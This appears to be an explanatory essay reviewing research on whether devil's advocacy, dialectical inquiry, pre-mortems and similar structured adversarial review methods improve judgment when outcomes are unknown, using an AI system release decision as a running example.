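# Does structured adversarial review improve judgment when no outcome feedback is available?

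## What is structured adversarial review, and how can it be tested?

Structured adversarial review is any set procedure in which an organisation assigns someone to find what is wrong with a judgment, plan or argument. Companies use it on strategic plans, intelligence agencies on assessments of foreign governments, and armed forces on operations. People who draw up a plan tend to notice whatever supports it, and colleagues with doubts often keep quiet. Making it someone's job to find fault is meant to bring out those doubts while there is still time to act on them.

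Organisations mostly use these procedures before anyone can know whether the judgment was right, so their value is hard to establish. After a review, people may feel less sure, or happier with how they reached the decision, and they will probably have a longer list of worries, but all of this can happen without the judgment becoming more accurate.

### Five methods applied to one decision

Suppose a team must judge whether a new system is safe to release. They have tested it for some months without a serious failure, and most of them think it is probably safe.

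In devil's advocacy, a person or subgroup has the job of criticising the proposal but need not offer an alternative. *Dialectical Approach*, a University of Udine guide, describes the usual steps: one manager argues for a plan, an appointed critic checks it for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevancies, and the two may then confront each other in front of the decision makers. The release team would pick one member to attack the case for release. She might point out that the testers all knew the system well and that ordinary users will not. Her role differs from authentic dissent, in which the critic actually holds the dissenting view, because she need not believe that the system is dangerous.

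Dialectical inquiry adds a counter-proposal built on opposite assumptions. Richard Mason presented the method for corporate planning in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969), arguing that a good planning technique should expose a plan's assumptions and also suggest more relevant ones. Half of the release team would defend release, assuming that users will behave much as the testers did and that any failures will build up slowly enough to notice. The other half would assume the opposite on both points, write a plan for holding the system back, and debate the first half. Richard Cosier, a management researcher who compared dialectical inquiry with devil's advocacy, regarded the required alternative as the fundamental difference between them. He also suggested that planners might get the same benefits from a devil's advocate without having to specify an alternative.

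In a pre-mortem, people assume that a plan has failed and try to explain why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the procedure. Once everyone knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Participants spend a few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until every reason has been listed. Afterwards, the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The release team would imagine that a year has passed, the system has caused a serious accident, and they have to explain it.

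Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) comes from intelligence work, and Richards Heuer described it in a chapter of the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts score each piece of evidence against every hypothesis in a matrix and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The release team might consider three hypotheses: the system is safe, it is dangerous in ways the tests would have revealed, or it is dangerous in ways they could not reveal. Months of clean results count heavily against the second hypothesis but fit the first and third equally well, so the evidence the team relied on does little to distinguish a safe system from one with hidden faults.

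A red team is a group that challenges an organisation's plans or assessments from an opponent's or outsider's viewpoint. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) is a manual for such groups. According to an April 2026 government notice about the handbook, red teamers apply a range of thinking techniques independently of the people whose work they examine, so a red team may well run its own pre-mortem or fill in its own ACH matrix. For the release decision, the company would give the safety case to people from outside the team and ask them to find flaws in it, perhaps by reasoning as a malicious user would. Computer security specialists also use the term for people who attack the system itself. That exercise is easier to learn from because attackers usually see at once whether an attack has worked.

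### Two kinds of missing feedback

Outcome feedback means learning afterwards whether a judgment was right. The people who make a judgment may never get it. For example, if the release team holds the system back, no one will find out whether it would have caused an accident. Separately, the reviewers may never learn whether their objections were sound.

Either gap can exist without the other. Klein describes a session on a project to supply algorithms to military air-campaign planners. A team member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting warned that one algorithm would not fit easily on some of the laptops used in the field and would take hours to run. The developers had already written a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. A team can check this kind of objection in an afternoon, long before it knows how the project will end. The reverse happens when a team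 changes its plan in response to an objection and the project succeeds. The team then knows the outcome but not whether the original plan would have failed.

Expertise depends on feedback, so decision makers who never see outcomes have little chance to correct their habits of judgment. Reviewers have the same problem if they never find out which of their objections were sound, and they may keep raising the same mistaken points for years.

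### Testing a method while withholding the answer

Researchers can test a method under these conditions with a known-answer task, in which they know the correct answer and the participants do not. The problem might be a fictional crime with a culprit, a forecasting question whose outcome has already occurred, or a document with errors the researchers planted. The researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the method, withhold the answer, and compare the results. While they work, the participants are in much the same position as the release team.

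According to Schweiger and colleagues, much of the research comparing devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry used multiple-cue probability learning. In this task, participants see one or more figures about a company, such as its current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts), and predict another, such as the ratio of its share price to its earnings. The standard version shows them the true value after each guess, so these studies bear on judgment without feedback only if the researchers withheld it. Schweiger and colleagues instead questioned whether earlier experimenters had implemented either method properly, and their own results hinted that the order in which participants saw the material affected the outcome.

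The choice of comparison also matters, because a method that beats an unchallenged expert report may still do no better than people given no report. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984), Charles Schwenk compared both methods with a control group and with an "expert" condition, in which decision makers start from a staff expert's analysis and proposal.

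Known-answer tasks are limited to problems small enough to have a known answer, which excludes real release decisions. Forecasts partly avoid this limit, because a team can review its judgment now and researchers can score it once the event has happened or failed to happen. Organisations seldom score their own judgments this way. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that US agencies regularly grade a sample of their finished reports for analytic quality, but that this grading does not cover whether the analysis was accurate.

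### What the yardsticks can show

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of correct answers on a task with known answers. When the task is to find errors in a document, the equivalent measure is the catch rate, the share of real errors that a reviewer finds. Researchers have to consider the catch rate together with the number of false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to every line will catch every error.

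Accuracy in this sense ignores how sure people were. For judgments in the form of probabilities, researchers often use the Brier score:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of judgments, *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the release team says there is a 90% chance that the system is safe, they score 0.01 if it is safe and 0.81 if it turns out to be dangerous. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. A careless forecaster can get lucky on one judgment, so a meaningful comparison needs many.

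Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated team gives each of fifty systems an 80% chance of being safe, about forty will prove safe. Calibration alone is a weak standard, because a team can meet it without knowing which systems to release. If 80% of all systems are safe, a team that says 80% every time is perfectly calibrated, even if it never looks at any of them.

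Researchers can measure coherence without knowing any outcomes, which makes it attractive for questions that nobody can settle. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Someone who gives a 70% chance that a system is safe and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it is unsafe is incoherent, because the two should add up to 100%. Taking ten points off each gives 60% and 40%, which improves the average Brier score either way, from 0.17 to 0.16 if the system is safe and from 0.37 to 0.36 if it is not. Repairing incoherence in this way improves accuracy only a little. Coherent probabilities can still be very inaccurate, as when someone says 99% safe and 1% unsafe about a system that is certain to fail.

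Many studies rely on softer measures, such as a panel's rating of quality. Cosier and Aplin (1980) randomly assigned 32 organisational planners from the United Way of America, a charity, to dialectical inquiry or one of three other planning conditions and had them write reports on the same case. The reports from the dialectical group were generally of lower quality, and judges found a more appropriate degree of risk in those from the devil's advocacy group. Trained readers can recognise a confused or one-sided report, so these ratings carry some information. But judges don't know how a strategic plan would have turned out, so they can reward clear writing and visible caution, and a method may improve both without bringing anyone closer to the right decision.

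Counting objections has a more obvious problem. A pre-mortem asks people to list reasons for failure, so they will list more than people who weren't asked, but a higher count doesn't mean the extra reasons are real flaws. The same caution applies to breadth of coverage. In a small pilot review, Artner and colleagues found that intelligence papers using structured techniques addressed a wider range of possible outcomes than other papers did. It is reasonable to want this from an analyst, but a paper can cover many outcomes and still get the main judgment wrong.

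Changes in confidence are easy to measure, but a fall in confidence is progress only if people were overconfident to begin with. If events of some kind happen with frequency *q* and a forecaster always gives them probability *p*, the average Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², where lower is better. Suppose a review lowers the release team's confidence that a system is safe from 95% to 80%, and does so for every system the team sees. If 80% of the systems are safe, the team's average score improves from about 0.18 to 0.16. If 95% are safe, the same drop in confidence worsens the score from about 0.05 to 0.07.

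Agreement between parties can also mislead. Two people may converge because one has shown the other an error, or because one is more senior, more stubborn or a better talker. They may also have shared a mistaken assumption from the start, which debate tends not to expose. Agreement matters to an organisation that has to act, but using it to measure accuracy requires some outside check on what the parties agreed about.

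### Effective challenge in banking, and the case of AI

Banks have long faced a version of this problem because they use mathematical models to estimate losses that may lie far in the future. In the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011), two US regulators asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. These challengers need incentives, competence and influence. The regulators also asked for outcomes analysis, in which banks compare a model's predictions with what happened.

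On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). They kept effective challenge and now describe the challengers as people with enough expertise, independence and organisational standing to bring about change. They also kept outcomes analysis, and specifically recommend it for evaluating expert judgment when a model depends heavily on that judgment. Banks face no supervisory criticism merely for departing from the new guidance, which does not cover generative or agentic AI. The agencies cite supervisory experience and industry feedback as the basis for the revisions. The guidance is therefore good evidence of what regulators consider sound practice, but much weaker evidence that challenge makes estimates more accurate.

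In November 2026 another of the regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed the AI that the April text left out. It issued a framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" (OCC, 2026). Independent challenge is part of one of the framework's sixteen components. The framework creates no enforceable standards, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC does suggest, however, that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm.

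Under the 2011 guidance, banks that lacked the data for a proper comparison were also to pay even more attention to the model's limitations, inform senior management of them, and consider measures such as adjusting the model's output or restricting its use. These sensible precautions limit the damage from a wrong model, but they don't help the bank find out whether the model is wrong.

Developers of advanced AI get no outcome feedback on the risks that worry people most. They make risk arguments, which use reasoning and evidence to show that the risk from an AI system is at or below some level, and outside reviewers have begun to challenge these arguments. A lender can check its estimates against the borrowers who default each month, but developers can't check theirs against a catastrophe that must never happen. Even a long record without a catastrophe gives limited evidence about the risk.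 If every release of a new system carried an independent 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe, there would still be about a 37% chance of getting through 100 releases without one. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, that figure would be about 90%. A hundred releases without a catastrophe would therefore somewhat favor a developer who had argued for the lower risk, but a critic who had argued for the higher one could still easily be right.

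## Do devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve group decisions?

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of methods such as devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry since Mason's 1969 paper. Groups that used one of these methods often did better than groups that only discussed the problem or relied on an expert's report. In the best-known experiments, however, doing better meant that judges preferred the group's written recommendations on a business case. Experiments in which the problem had a right answer have given less consistent results, although two later ones favour devil's advocacy.

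### Mason's company study and the first doubts

In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, Mason reported a field study at RMK Abrasives. The company's top executives had split into two camps that disagreed about almost every basic question of how to run it, and a deadline left no time to test either camp's assumptions. According to Simko's (1992) doctoral dissertation, *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, Mason presented both sides of the dispute himself. He showed that each ordinary operating figure, such as profit or return on investment, fitted either plan. The executives were really disagreeing about assumptions that the figures could not settle, though they had thought they were arguing over the figures. Mason kept new evidence out of the debate, and afterwards asked the executives to write a new plan with the contradictions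 in mind.

Mason's collaborator Ian Mitroff later developed a fuller procedure with James Emshoff. Managers list the assumptions behind each existing strategy, then negate them and check whether the same data would support a counter-strategy. After pooling all the strategies and assumptions, they rate each assumption by how much the plan depends on it and how certain they are of it, and build the final strategy on the assumptions they can accept. The team deciding whether to release a new system would probably rate "users will behave as the testers did" as very important but far from certain, and so would know to investigate it before release.

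Executives generally liked the method, but Cosier, Ruble and Aplin objected in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* (1978) that the field studies had not shown better plans or better objective performance. The studies could not have shown this, because none of them compared dialectical inquiry with another method. A company might have produced an equally good plan by spending the same hours in an ordinary planning meeting.

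Mitroff replied that the critics had misunderstood the purpose of dialectical inquiry. He saw it as a way for people with a real stake in a problem to learn about it and invent new options, whereas in laboratory tests naive participants choose among options supplied to them. He has a point that the experiments leave out this learning and invention. Still, a new option helps only if it is better than the old ones and the group can recognise that it is, so the group still has to judge the options accurately.

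### What the experimental groups did

Experimenters have mostly compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with two baselines. One is the expert condition, in which nothing contradicts the staff expert's plan. The other is consensus, in which a group discusses the problem until it reaches a decision everyone can accept, and nobody is assigned to object.

The terms "devil's advocacy" and "dialectical inquiry" cover very different activities. Fjermestad calls participation passive when people only read the plan and the critique or counterplan, often alone, and active when group members do the criticising or debating themselves. Fjermestad found that results depend partly on which kind the researchers used. The United Way planners in Cosier and Aplin's study received their materials by post and worked alone. Simko was not surprised that they did poorly with dialectical inquiry, since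 they never had the debate that was supposed to make it work.

Comparing the passive version with expert advice has another weakness. Participants in the passive version read two analyses of the problem, a plan and a critique, while those in the expert condition read only one. If the first group decides better, either the disagreement or the extra analysis could be the reason. A fairer comparison would also give the expert group a document that supports the plan and is as long as the critique.

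Consensus is the more useful of the two baselines for organisations, because most already hold meetings and need to know whether an appointed critic improves on ordinary discussion.

### Forecasts from a few figures

Cosier's prediction experiments used multiple-cue tasks, which researchers can score without any judges. To set the true value, they use a formula such as

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + e$$

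Here *y* is the number to forecast, the *x*s are the cues, the *w*s are their weights, and *e* is random noise. Participants see the cues but not the weights. The noise limits how accurate forecasts can be. If the cues explain 64% of the variation in *y*, even forecasts made with the exact weights would correlate at only 0.8 with the true values.

Schwenk and Cosier (1980) used a task of this kind in *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods*. According to Simko, 96 business undergraduates forecast a company's price/earnings ratio from its current ratio, its inventory turnover (how quickly it sells its goods) and its debt relative to its equity. Some received only an expert's plan, others the plan with a critique, and others the plan with a counterplan. Schwenk and Cosier concluded that a critique encourages people to form their own assumptions from the data.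 People who see two contradictory plans may just pick one.

In another of these experiments, Cosier and colleagues gave 84 MBA students sets of forecasting problems, along with advice that either conflicted or roughly agreed. The students found the conflicting advice more helpful, but it made no significant difference to the accuracy of their forecasts, so asking only for their opinions would have made it look effective.

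Later results did not settle whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry was better. Cosier (1980) varied the decision context and the difficulty of participants' goals and found no significant difference overall between the two methods. Context seemed to matter when people used dialectical inquiry, and so did the order in which participants encountered the contexts. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found similar hints of an order effect.

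In 1982 Schwenk gave some students both a critique and a counterplan. These students and the devil's advocacy group did better than students who had the expert plan alone or with a counterplan. This suggests that the critique produced the improvement. But Simko reports that two other researchers, Chanin and Shapiro, complained that Schwenk had "reinvented the wheel", because criticism had always belonged in dialectical inquiry. The experimenters, they argued, had removed it and then discovered that it helped. If they are right, devil's advocacy has outperformed only a reduced, written version of dialectical inquiry.

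Task design may explain some of the inconsistency. A critique should help when the expert is wrong and may do harm when the expert is right. Suppose a critic persuades people to move halfway from the expert's forecast to their own. If the expert's forecast is 6 points too high and theirs is 2 points too high, their error falls from 6 to 4. If the errors are swapped, it rises from 2 to 4. Devil's advocacy will therefore appear to work in experiments where most of the experts are misleading, and may appear to do harm where most are good. Its effect in an organisation likewise depends on how often the organisation's plans are wrong, which it seldom knows.

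The feedback in the standard version of these tasks may also inflate the apparent value of a critique, because a critique could help participants notice sooner from the feedback that the expert's advice is failing. They cannot notice this when the outcome of a decision stays hidden.

Business games raise a similar difficulty because players who see their profits can adjust as they go. Cosier and colleagues had 108 undergraduates run a small simulated shop for eight rounds, setting prices, product mix, advertising and promotions. After the second round, the students received either no advice or an expert plan, which came alone, with a critique or with a counterplan. Those with the critique earned more than those with the plan alone or the counterplan in all three simulated markets, but more than those with no advice in only two. Profit can be scored without a judge's opinion, but Simko does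 not say whether the students saw their profits between rounds.

Simko's own experiments used a longer computer game in which teams ran competing companies. He tested undergraduates, MBA students and working managers, and scored them on measures that included return on investment. Teams using dialectical inquiry outperformed consensus teams, as did teams using dialectical exchange, a variant he designed. The dialectical exchange teams also reported significantly less conflict than the dialectical inquiry teams. All teams received a report at the end of each simulated year, so they were learning from results. The experiments are therefore good evidence that structured argument can help a group run something over time, but weaker evidence that it improves a single judgment made before any results arrive.

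### Business cases scored by judges

The experiments most often cited in support of these methods gave participants no outcome feedback, but they also had no right answer to score decisions against. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) asked groups of MBA students to analyse a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. Management educators and researchers then rated each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Simko reports that the judges rated the work of the dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups above that of the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry groups did better than devil's advocacy groups at bringing assumptions to the surface. A written case has no later outcome, so neither the students nor the judges had outcome feedback.

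*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) used the same design to test whether groups made good use of their members. The dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups produced better work than the average of their members' individual work and, according to Simko, better work than their best member. The consensus groups showed no significant advantage on either comparison. A group can beat its members' average by deferring to the most able member, but to beat that member it has to combine contributions or correct mistakes that even that member made. However, the study still measured quality by ratings.

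*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied fast-advancing middle managers involved in strategic planning, because students may argue differently from people who make such decisions for a living. Groups using either conflict method again made significantly better decisions than consensus groups, and this time the two methods did not differ. With practice, groups using any of the three approaches made better decisions in less time, so the gain from practice may have little to do with conflict. As in the student experiments, the task was a strategic decision with no known correct answer.

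Managers in the conflict groups said they had re-examined their own assumptions more, but they were less willing to accept their group's decision. In the 1986 experiment, students in the consensus groups were likewise more satisfied, more accepting of the decision and keener to go on working together. Managers usually see lower acceptance as a drawback, since people who doubt a plan may carry it out badly. It could also reflect healthy doubt about an uncertain decision. The experiments can't show which interpretation is right, because nobody knows how much confidence the decisions deserved.

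A serious objection to relying on the judges' ratings is that dialectical inquiry requires people to state and question their assumptions, and the judges were scoring assumptions. A group that follows the procedure will state and defend its assumptions in the document it hands in, and a management professor is likely to reward that whether or not the company in the case would have prospered. Consensus groups may have discussed the same points without writing them down. The experiments may therefore have partly measured whether groups followed their instructions.

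The objection doesn't invalidate the results, because the judges rated both the recommendations and the assumptions higher. Their ratings support the claim that structured conflict produces more carefully reasoned proposals, but not yet that it produces more accurate judgments.

Results have been broadly similar when groups communicate by computer. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, gave a case problem to groups working face to face or by computer. Devil's advocacy groups considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry or an expert's report. Computer groups also considered more alternatives than face-to-face groups and were happier with the process, but needed more rounds of voting to agree. Because the comparison was with expert advice, the experiment does not show that devil's advocacy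 beats ordinary discussion. In Fjermestad's *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (2005), dispersed groups communicating by computer made equally effective decisions whether they used dialectical inquiry or a consensus procedure.

### What reviewers made of the experiments

The results were mixed enough that reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same studies. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, tried to resolve one such dispute by combining the results statistically, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise his second meta-analysis, published in 1990, as showing that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. Valacich and Schwenk (1995) wrote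 that earlier research had shown both methods to be better than expert-based approaches without conflict.

The finding for devil's advocacy is the more dependable of the two, partly because later experiments also favoured it. But pooling studies does not remove a weakness they share. If many of them compare a critique with an unchallenged expert report, their average shows only how the critique performs against such a report, however precise that average is. Averaging forecasts scored against true values with reports scored by judges also mixes two meanings of "better", more accurate and more highly rated.

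Fjermestad's later review found that case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while laboratory experiments favour devil's advocacy. He notes that managers and leaders play a part in the field studies but are absent from the experiments. Perhaps only people who know the business well can build a credible counterplan, whereas a student can write a decent critique in half an hour. The difference could also come from a weaker standard of proof in field studies, where researchers have often relied on participants' reports that the process was useful, without testing an alternative.

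Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed research relevant to twelve techniques that intelligence analysts use and judged the evidence for devil's advocacy moderate to strong. He concluded that conflict tends to improve the quality of analysis. This fairly summarizes experiments like those above, but it also relies on quality as a measure, as they do.

### When each member holds a vital clue

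Researchers can measure the quality of a group's decision without using judges or giving the group feedback by dividing the evidence for the right answer among its members. In a simple example, four people are choosing between two job candidates, Adams and Baker. All four have read the same four points in Adams's favour, and each has also read two points in Baker's favour that no one else has seen. Each person knows four points for Adams and two for Baker, so they all start out preferring Adams. If they pooled what they know, they would count eight points for Baker and four for Adams. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Groups often choose the wrong candidate because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

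Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that teams of this kind using devil's advocacy made better decisions than those using free discussion. This result matters more than another high rating from judges, because the researchers had built a superior option into the problem and the teams had to find it without feedback on their progress. The comparison is also relevant in practice, because most organisations would otherwise use free discussion.

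The same teams had more personal friction, and Waddell and colleagues warn that this could make a good decision harder to carry out. They recommend the method only for teams already used to constructive criticism, and they caution that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. In the hiring example, a critic who attacks Adams may prompt someone to mention a point for Baker, but the critic knows only two of Baker's eight advantages and cannot supply the rest. The more strongly the shared facts favor Adams, the less reason the others have to look for points in Baker's favor.

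A little arithmetic shows why those separate facts are so valuable. Suppose two people make unbiased forecasts whose errors have the same variance, σ², and the errors have correlation ρ. The error variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Averaging two forecasts with equal error variance removes half of that variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but only a tenth if the correlation is 0.8. Consistent with this, De Dreu and Weingart cite team research in which members whose recommendations were uncorrelated or negatively correlated contributed more as a unit than members who tended to agree. An assigned critic with the same information as everyone else doesn't add an independent forecast, so the critic has to help by finding an error in the reasoning or by getting others to say what they know.

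In *Implications of an Assigned Devil's Advocate Role in a Negotiations Context*, Kasi (2018) randomly assigned 148 participants to groups of four, with or without a devil's advocate. The groups did Lost at Sea, an exercise in which people rank salvaged items by their value for survival and researchers compare the ranking with an expert's. Groups with a devil's advocate produced more accurate solutions but felt less cohesive, and reported trust did not differ significantly. The study of middle managers found the same combination, though with rated quality instead of accuracy. Kasi's study is a student thesis with about 37 groups, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

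*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reports that Chiang and colleagues added a devil's advocate run by a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to group risk-prediction tasks. The AI advocate led teams to examine the information more carefully and could improve their decisions under the right conditions.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a related experiment without an assigned opponent. Groups had to pick the correct candidate, with some facts known to everyone and others known only to individual members. With an LLM as facilitator, 56.5% of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6% of groups without one. The odds of a correct choice were 2.69 times as high with facilitation, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 6.28. If a facilitator can help a group find the right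 answer without attacking anyone's view, part of the benefit of an appointed critic may come from a more organised discussion. Testing this would require an experiment that compares a facilitator with an appointed critic on the same task, with the same amount of time.

### Disagreement inside real firms

*The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018) combined data from 78 articles on disagreement among top managers about their firm's strategy. Such disagreement was associated with worse decisions and worse firm performance, although many management writers had expected it to improve both. It was also associated with worse relationships among the managers, and it disrupted how they exchanged and discussed information. According to the paper, firms had not yet benefited from having many views at the top.

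This result is evidence against the view that conflict in itself improves decisions, but it is weaker evidence against devil's advocacy. The managers in these firms believed the views they argued for, often with budgets and careers at stake, whereas an assigned critic argues a given position for an hour. Poor performance may also have caused some of the conflict, since executives whose firm is doing badly have more to disagree about. And a firm's results depend on much besides the quality of its judgments.

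The two bodies of research fit together if the effect of conflict depends on its intensity. De Dreu and Weingart cite an experiment in which teams made better decisions when their members started with different preferences, but they add that the benefit breaks down quickly as conflict becomes more intense. A formal procedure might keep disagreement mild enough to be useful by limiting who criticizes what, and for how long. Simko's study offers some support for this idea, because its dialectical exchange teams performed about as well as its dialectical inquiry teams and had less conflict.

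Keeping such a procedure going inside an institution is harder. The US intelligence agencies tried to make devil's advocacy a regular part of their analysis after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War*, describes that attempt as a failure whose lessons encouraged later efforts to challenge official assessments. Most experimental groups never face this problem because, as Simko remarks, their members do not have to work together the next morning. Kasi concluded from the loss of cohesion in the Lost at Sea groups that devil's advocacy may suit people who meet once better than people who have to keep working together.

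## Does an assigned critic work as well as one who believes the objection?

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether a devil's advocate is as useful as someone who believes the objection. She had sincere and assigned dissenters argue from the same script. People who heard the sincere dissenter considered the problem more evenly and thought of more solutions. The problems had no right answers, though, so these experiments can't show which kind of dissent makes judgments more accurate. Assigned advocates have helped in several experiments where AI models argue before a judge about questions that have right answers.

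### One script, two kinds of dissenter

Nemeth began the first experiment in 1998 with three graduate students and describes it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants in groups of four, separated by partitions, discussed a personal injury case by computer. Each group had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000 to "over $525,000". Nemeth knew from earlier testing that people would favour a low award, and every participant started below $150,000.

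The messages that participants saw from the rest of the group were preprogrammed. Each participant learned that two of the others agreed with her. In one condition the remaining member agreed too. In another he sincerely favoured a high award, and in a third he argued for one because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

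Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts, separated participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read, and noted which side each thought favoured. People who faced the sincere dissenter had the most ideas of their own and gave balanced attention to both sides. People who faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position, which Nemeth and colleagues call bolstering.

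Nemeth concludes that the advocate had the opposite of the intended effect. This conclusion rests on comparing the advocate with a sincere dissenter, so it doesn't establish that people would have been less one-sided with no dissenter at all. Bolstering also isn't necessarily a mistake. If a low award was reasonable, people who heard a weak argument for a high one and thought of good replies were reasoning well.

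Participants in that experiment didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, which might explain why they discounted the role. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore varied what participants knew about the dissenter's real opinion. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed in dissenting comments from a script. She was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to agree with the majority, and one known to believe what she had been told to argue. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could, and the researchers scored the solutions' number and quality.

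Sincere dissent produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three versions of devil's advocacy, which did not differ from one another on any measure. Nemeth's account for general readers gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so readers can't tell from it how large the advantage was.

People may have a sound reason to pay more attention to a sincere dissenter, because her disagreement is itself evidence. In terms of the release team's decision,

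$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{objection})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{objection})}=\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})}\times\frac{P(\text{objection}\mid\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{objection}\mid\text{safe})}$$

Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is unsafe, and one member would sincerely object to 60% of unsafe systems but only 20% of safe ones. Her objection is three times as likely if the system is unsafe, so the odds that it is unsafe rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or a 25% chance. An appointed critic objects to every system, so the objection itself leaves the chance at 10%, and only the content of the critic's arguments can change it.

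This can't fully explain Nemeth's results. In one condition everybody knew that the advocate believed her own argument, and she still did no better than the other advocates. Business Standard's *Book Extract*, on contrarian teams, suggests that devil's advocates often fail to challenge vigorously because they have little to gain from it. That may well happen in real meetings, but it can't explain a difference between two people reading the same script. Nemeth's own explanation is that people respond differently to someone playing a role because there is no point in trying to change that person's mind.

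A team that agrees about everything has no sincere dissenter. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth recommends a practice used by the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After deciding to buy a stock, its staff spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then have to answer questions about it. Nemeth thinks this comes about as close to real dissent as a procedure can. It requires more effort than ten minutes of devil's advocacy, but Nemeth offers no evidence that the memos have improved the firm's choices.

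### Disagreement and the search for evidence

Bolstering matters more if it stops people from looking for new information. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied this with 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies, working in groups of three. In some groups, all three members had individually preferred the same option, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. The study measured how strongly each group favoured information that supported its preferred option.

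Real disagreement did more to prevent this one-sided search than devil's advocacy did. Confidence played an important part in the effect, which suggests that members of divided groups felt less sure of their preference and were therefore more willing to read the case against it. The participants were working adults. Search balance is a measure closer to accuracy than a list of thoughts, because a balanced search can turn up facts that change the answer, but it does not show that the divided groups chose better.

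The two kinds of dissent may also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, asked groups of three to divide money between two alternatives over several decisions. Escalation, the tendency to keep backing a losing course or put more into it, fell in groups that had real disagreement and also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the procedure makes it easier for someone with real doubts to keep voicing them. Less escalation is an improvement only if the group should have stopped, and the researchers discuss whether the groups were behaving rationally.

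The best evidence about accuracy comes from hidden-profile experiments, in which group members have to pool separate facts to find the right answer. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate, and disagreement beforehand improved decisions. Waddell and colleagues found that an appointed devil's advocate also helped with a hidden profile. Real and assigned dissent therefore both have some support on tasks with a right answer, but they were tested in separate experiments, so these results can't show which helps more.

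### Advocates with no opinion of their own

When a language model plays devil's advocate, everyone knows it has no stake in the decision. Researchers have tried this partly because the model has no personal relationships to damage by objecting.

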